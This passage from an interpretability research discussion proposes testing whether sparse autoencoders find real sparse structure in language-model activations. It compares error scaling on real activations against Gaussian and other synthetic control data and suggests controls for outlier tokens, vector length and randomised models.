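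This exact test may not have been published, but two experiments come close. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error was proportional to the dictionary's width to the power of −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations. Ignoring any constant term, a dictionary ten times as wide would reduce the error by about 9% on the Gaussian data and 45% on the real data. Some of this difference could come from the covariance, because the Gaussian data were not designed to match that of the real activations.

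Heap and colleagues compared artificial sparse data and GloVe word vectors with Gaussian data of the same mean and variance. SAEs could encode the sparse data much more sparsely than the matching Gaussian data at the same explained variance. The gap was smaller for the word vectors. Correlations between entries can still differ when the variance matches. Their main comparison measured sparsity by the size of the activations instead of L0, and they did not run the comparison on activations from a trained language model.

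Any such test on a language model would need to separate out very large activations, such as those on the first token in Llama-3.1-8B. A Gaussian copy would spread their variance over all its vectors, which would change the problem the SAE has to solve. Leaving out the first token and measuring the error outside the dominant direction would make the comparison fairer.

There is almost certainly some gap, since ICA has already found strongly non-Gaussian directions in language models. The size of the gap, and how it changes with L0 and dictionary width, would be more informative than its existence. The mixed view predicts a large gap outside the subspace of the dense variables and, if those variables are roughly Gaussian, little or no gap within it.

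Clusters, curved shapes and differences in vector length are also non-Gaussian, so they could produce a gap without sparse features. Rescaling the artificial vectors to the lengths of the real ones would control for length. Artificial data made of clusters or circles would show how large a gap those structures can produce. Running the same comparison on a randomised transformer would help show how much of the sparse structure is learned and how much comes from the text and architecture.
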